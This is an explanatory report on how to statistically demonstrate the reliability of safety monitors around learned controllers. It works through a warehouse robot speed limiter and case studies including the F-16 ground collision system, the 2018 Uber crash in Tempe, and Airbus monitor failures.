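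More simulation can close part of the gap. To show with 95% confidence that the limiter misses fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, an engineer needs about 300,000 demands without a miss. Each version in CARLA produced at most 2,400 demands, one per trip. The warehouse network makes one demand every ten hours, so 300,000 demands would take 3 million hours of simulated driving. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would need 300 hours, or nearly two weeks. A warehouse that retrains its network every week would need almost twice as many simulators to finish testing each version before the next one arrives.

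The result would depend on which conditions the simulator includes. If the simulated floors are always dry, the limiter could pass all 300,000 trials and still fail on the wet ramps.

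## What operating records show

Machines in service encounter conditions, such as wet ramps, that a simulator may leave out, so their records can show missed demands that no experiment has reproduced. These records build up slowly, however, and a short calculation gives the number of operating hours needed to support a reliability claim.

### How many hours a claim needs

If a machine fails *r* times per hour on average, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A record of 3/*r* hours without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*. For the warehouse robot's tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, the required record is 30 million hours, or 3.4 years for a thousand robots running continuously. One injury in that time raises the requirement to 47 million hours, and two raise it to 63 million.

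The test also often fails machines that meet the target. A robot whose true rate is half the tolerable rate would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot would need a true rate about 1/28 of the tolerable rate.

Counting demands on the limiter is quicker than counting injuries. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 representative demands without a miss. A thousand robots, each with one demand every ten hours, would produce that many in 125 days. A separate instrument must check each demand, because the limiter's log omits the skids.

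### Why testing cannot reach extreme targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to observe a failure in testing an aircraft system. A system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

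Software engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. After programmers had removed six bugs from one program, its failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to about 1 in 1,300. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target once 23 bugs had been removed. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years at ten tests a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

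Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing to meet the same target. They doubt that real-time systems qualify, since a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second.

A speed limiter comes closer to the exception if each demand counts as one input. On a test track where each demand takes ten seconds, 300,000 demands would take 35 days and wear out about 13 brakes. Testing this way works only if the engineer can reproduce the mix of demands the network makes. It does not help with false trips, because any sensor reading could cause one.

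Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of completing another billion.

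Fixing bugs has shown diminishing returns. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure that the testers could then claim. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Programmers find the faults that cause frequent errors first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

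They prefer to design the surroundings so that nobody needs an extreme reliability figure. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The warehouse budget is stricter, allowing the monitor as a whole to fail on only 1 demand in 50,000. If the nuclear limit applied to a limiter that runs on software, the network could make only one demand every 50 hours instead of one every ten.

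### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor who has seen a limiter's design reviews and proofs already has some idea of how reliable it is. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the operating record, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could justify so much detail, and when the record contains no failures, the details they made up can determine the result.

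Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, have the assessor state only the confidence *s* that the system meets a design goal *g*, which is stricter than the rate *r* to be claimed. Among all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement, the method then uses the least favourable. That belief places the confidence *s* exactly at the goal and everything else just above *r*, where a clean record does least to rule it out. To reach a final confidence *c*, the system must run without failure for about

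*n* = ln[(1 − *s*)*c* / *s*(1 − *c*)] / (*r* − *g*)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to automated cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

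With the same starting beliefs, the warehouse would need 7.5 million hours or 52 million hours instead of 30 million. A strong prior therefore reduces the required hours by only a factor of four, far short of a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point with an example. An observer who expects a million hours without failure after a test of only a thousand must have held nearly all of that belief before the test began.

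Once failures occur, the conservative method requires many more miles than the classical one. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 fatalities, the classical method requires 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion. Under the conservative method, no record is long enough to support a claim stricter than the design goal.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simple, non-learned safety subsystems, which engineers can verify with conventional methods. This approach suits a speed limiter, but they add that changes in the learned part alter which failures the subsystem has to handle.

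The budget limits the average rate of injuries, whereas these calculations give the confidence that the rate is below a bound. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable belief for one of these quantities is not the least favourable for the other, and that reusing it makes the result too optimistic.

### What the log has to record

Even a cautious method can mislead if the log leaves out detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a driving monitor that allows or overrides each proposed action. The monitor can fail by missing a demand or tripping falsely. They compare logs that record the type of each failure with logs that record only that a failure occurred.

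Until a failure occurs, a log that records only whether the monitor failed supports the same claims as one that also records the type of failure. If the monitor then fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor with the less detailed log would need some 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor who knows the type of failure would need around 10 trillion more. No number of correct decisions would be enough if that assessor could not rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way.

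Knowing less about the failures can give more confidence because it deprives a sceptic of an argument. If the log records a false trip, the sceptic can say that a good limiter hardly ever trips falsely, so this one is probably not good. The sceptic can't argue this if the log records only "failure". Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the log and use the lowest. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two missed demands, two false trips or one of each.

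Labelling the failures takes work because, when a robot brakes and nobody gets hurt, the outcome doesn't show whether the braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as Terrosi and colleagues did by replaying simulated crashes. Researchers have done the same with data from public roads and also modelled how other road users might have reacted. Errors in the model used for the reconstruction can make the labels wrong.

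These calculations also assume that each decision is an independent trial. A robot that spends six dry months on level floors makes many decisions but tests the limiter in few conditions. Salako and Muhammad let the assessor doubt the assumption, and found that confidence first rises with a clean record and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long clean record starts to suggest that conditions were easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that this decline need not happen for protection software simple enough to have no faults, but that assessors cannot claim such simplicity for driving software based on machine learning. A log that records floor, load and lighting at each demand would let the assessor see whether the difficult conditions had occurred.

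### What survives an update

All these records describe one version of the network. Zhao and colleagues asked how much of version A's record counts towards version B if an assessor has a stated level of confidence that B is no worse than A. In their example, version A has just completed the 69 million fatality-free miles needed to support the claim made for it.

| Confidence that version B is no worse | Further fatality-free miles that version B needs |
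|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that version A needed when assessed on its own, because that assessment started from a 90% belief that A met the design goal, while the assessment of version B starts only from the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. An assessor with equally good evidence about version B's own design would do better to use that.

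It is hard to justify 99% confidence that retraining a network made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a development method by its past results: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other evidence, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 99%, a warehouse that retrains weekly would need 98 updates in a row that made nothing worse, which takes almost two years. It would also have to know that each of those updates had made nothing worse, which is as hard to establish as it is for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit.

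The same question arises when the surroundings change but the network stays fixed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it does not reduce the remaining 10% doubt about the comparison. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

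After a network update, the warehouse can remeasure only how often the new network produces each type of demand. It can keep its figures for the sensor, the logic unit and the share of each type that the limiter handles. This does not reduce the measurement needed for skids, which the limiter cannot detect. The warehouse would have replaced that network 17 times by the time a thousand robots had produced the 300,000 demands needed.

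### Simulating rare failures

Engineers use rare-event simulation to try to avoid these waiting times. They run the dangerous cases more often than they occur in operation and correct for this afterwards. In importance sampling, an engineer draws test cases *x* from a convenient distribution *q* instead of the real distribution *p*, then weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

In the budget, wet ramps account for 1 demand in 1,000, and a tenth of those demands end in a skid. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 demands would probably contain no skid. If the engineer places half the simulated demands on wet ramps, about 50 of them end in a skid. Wet ramps are then 500 times as common as in the budget, so each skid counts as 1/500. The estimate is 50 × 1/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the budget's rate.

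In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. They varied the aircraft's distance and angle of approach in a flight simulator and counted each undetected runway as a failure. After each result they updated a statistical model and used it to choose the next test, either near the edge of the failure region or where the model was most uncertain. They then estimated the failure probability by importance sampling on this model, which took little compute to run. The method needed orders of magnitude fewer simulations than plain sampling, and the company Xwing was using it to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

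Subset simulation splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 might be split into five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, every step slightly closer to a collision than the last. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), people who test automated driving in industry already use such techniques and see the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation. Moss and colleagues had only two variables for the runway detector.

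Other methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A reinforcement learning agent that chose the errors caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which searches for varied and more plausible errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of those, the truck could not physically have stopped in time. In the other five, the planner failed.

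The 2,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence only that collisions happen in fewer than about 1 in 670 such manoeuvres. The guided searches show that collisions can still happen, but the 94.6% figure measures how well the agent attacks, not how often the truck would crash. To estimate a crash rate, engineers would need to know how often such sensor errors occur. Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's sensor errors and instead used an error limit that the sensors are supposed to meet.

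*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that do not relate the numbers of ordinary and critical test cases to how often each kind occurs on real roads. Its example is a public ranking of driving software that adds up failures from both kinds. In the warehouse, likewise, if a retrained network speeds on wet ramps ten times as often as the old one, the weight of 1/500 is wrong by a factor of ten, and only records from the new network can correct it.

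### The F-16's collision system

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, is the best-documented safety envelope around a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. According to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), it first alerts the pilot and takes over if the pilot doesn't respond. A demand on the system arises when, for example, a pilot faints under high acceleration or loses track of which way is up.

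Lockheed Martin credits its F-16 anti-crash system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. These saves are strong evidence that the system can prevent crashes, because the aircraft would probably have hit the ground without it. But they are weak evidence about its coverage, meaning the share of impending crashes it prevents. Even if those 12 were the only times the system was needed, we could say with 95% confidence only that its coverage is above about 78%. If it had also failed to prevent three other crashes, its observed coverage would be 80%.

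The total is also reported without the number of flight hours or false pull-ups. The developers had feared that false pull-ups would make pilots switch the system off, but the twelve saved aircraft suggest that pilots have left it on. To judge whether the 1.5-second nuisance criterion holds in service, an analyst would need a record of every activation, labeled as necessary or unnecessary.

Taiwan has flown F-16s without the system. In December 2025 a pilot fainted in a hard turn and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from another pilot woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). In one of the earlier accidents, in 2018, a jet hit a mountain. Taiwan then asked for the system, but its older aircraft had analogue flight controls, and converting them took years. The air force now expects to finish by the end of 2028.

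In January 2026 another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, cautioned in the NOWnews report against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. In May the air force said a computer failure might have caused the crash, though the manufacturer was still decoding the flight recorder.

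If the fault was in the mission computer, it would have both created the demand for the monitor and disabled it. Such a fault belongs in the shared-equipment term of Littlewood and Rushby's bound. A list of saves cannot show this weakness because it includes only occasions when the shared equipment worked.

The record may not carry over to new pilots or new versions of the system either. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026), a US Air Force photo caption, says the service is expanding and upgrading the system, so the total of saves spans more than one version. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the service has also begun testing modified F-16s that AI agents can fly. An AI agent does not lose consciousness, but it may dive toward the ground for reasons that no human pilot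 would have. Coverage depends on the mix of errors, and the 12 saves come from human errors.

### Emergency braking in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

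The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait for one second, because the developers worried about false alarms. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers 18 metres in that time. After the delay, the system would brake at full strength only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow gradually and sound a warning for the human operator, who had been looking at a phone.

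The nearest thing to an independent monitor was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Like the replayed crashes in CARLA, these simulations estimate what a monitor would have added, but they cover only variations of a single demand.

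Whether the one-second delay is a reasonable trade-off between false trips and missed demands depends on how often the operator responds in time. Each unnecessary emergency stop risks a rear-end collision, and if the operator is attentive, few missed demands would lead to harm. But an operator who watches a car drive itself for hours has little to do, so the probability of a timely response may be far lower than in ordinary driving. Uber's design provided no automatic protection when the operator failed to respond in time.

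### Monitors that checked the wrong thing

In several aircraft incidents, the monitors worked as specified. In May 1997 an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled near West Palm Beach and rolled violently. The software behind the pilots' displays treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data and reset itself. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the displays went blank for a few seconds while the pilots were trying to recover. The designers had treated readings that were implausible in normal flight as false, an assumption that is least reliable in an emergency.

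In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine although there was fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever reported better health was in control. The one in control could no longer send its results to the rest of the aircraft, so automatic fuel transfer stopped and no low-fuel warning reached the crew. A backup warning stayed off because it was set to work only if both computers had failed, and neither reported that it had. A check on whether fuel was reaching the engines' tanks would have measured the hazard more directly than a check on the computers' health.

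Littlewood and Rushby mention a third case, an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. A sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow produced false spikes, and a poor algorithm let some through. The aircraft's protective functions responded to a danger that did not exist and pushed the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this software had no diverse backup, so the processing of sensor data can be a single point of failure even when other parts of the system have diverse backups.

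A PFH that counts only worn or broken parts would include none of these failures. A proof that the code met its specification would not have prevented the first two, because the specifications were wrong. Tests could have revealed all three, but only if they had included a roll faster than 40 degrees per second, a computer that was working but sending no output, and two spikes in quick succession. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent question is whether wheel speed still measures the robot's speed after something has gone wrong.

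### What operators publish and leave out

Public records usually don't include the data needed to calculate a monitor's coverage or its false trip rate. Coverage requires the number of demands and the number missed, while the false trip rate requires the operating hours and a judgement on whether each intervention was needed.

| Record | What it counts | What an estimate of coverage still needs |
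|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin's total for the F-16 | Pilots and aircraft saved | Missed demands; also flight hours and false pull-ups |
| Disengagement reports for automated cars | Occasions when a human driver took over | Interventions by the monitor, and whether each was needed |
| Warner and colleagues' truck tests | Simulated collisions and near misses | How often the truck's safety overrides acted, and how often such sensor errors occur |
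| Accident investigations | One failure in detail | The demands that the same monitor handled |

Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Disengagements may fall because the learned controller makes fewer errors, because drivers have become less attentive, or because drivers do not notice the remaining errors.

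The truck tests are the most recent company disclosure about rules around a driving system. Warner and colleagues, three of whom work for Torc Robotics, say that the planner selects paths according to a hierarchy of rules and has safety overrides. They report that the whole system survived 2,000 random trials, but not how often the overrides acted. If the overrides acted in hundreds of trials, the truck's safety would depend heavily on them, and a new version of the planner could change the result.

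The same gap matters for factory robots. A count of protective stops alone would combine stops that protected people in danger with stops triggered by visitors who stepped briefly into a scanner's field. If a manufacturer published the number of stops per thousand hours and the share that proved necessary, buyers could estimate a demand rate for their own safety assessments. Companies may hesitate because a high number looks bad, although it could equally result from a cautious limit or a crowded factory.

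An operator can use counts of safeguard failures internally before anyone gets hurt. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) updates each safeguard's estimated reliability from the number of times it failed in operation. In one of its examples, the estimate for a safeguard is about 96%, and the overall risk then exceeds its target even if no harm has occurred.

The paper adds a rule for safeguards that staff relax over time. If they let a machine drift further from its path before the safeguard acts, the log should still count every breach of the original limit. Suppose the warehouse raised its robots' speed limit from 1.5 to 1.7 metres per second to reduce false trips. The log would show fewer demands if it counted only speeds above 1.7, so it should keep counting speeds above 1.5 to show how much more often the robots now travel too fast for the original protective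 distance.
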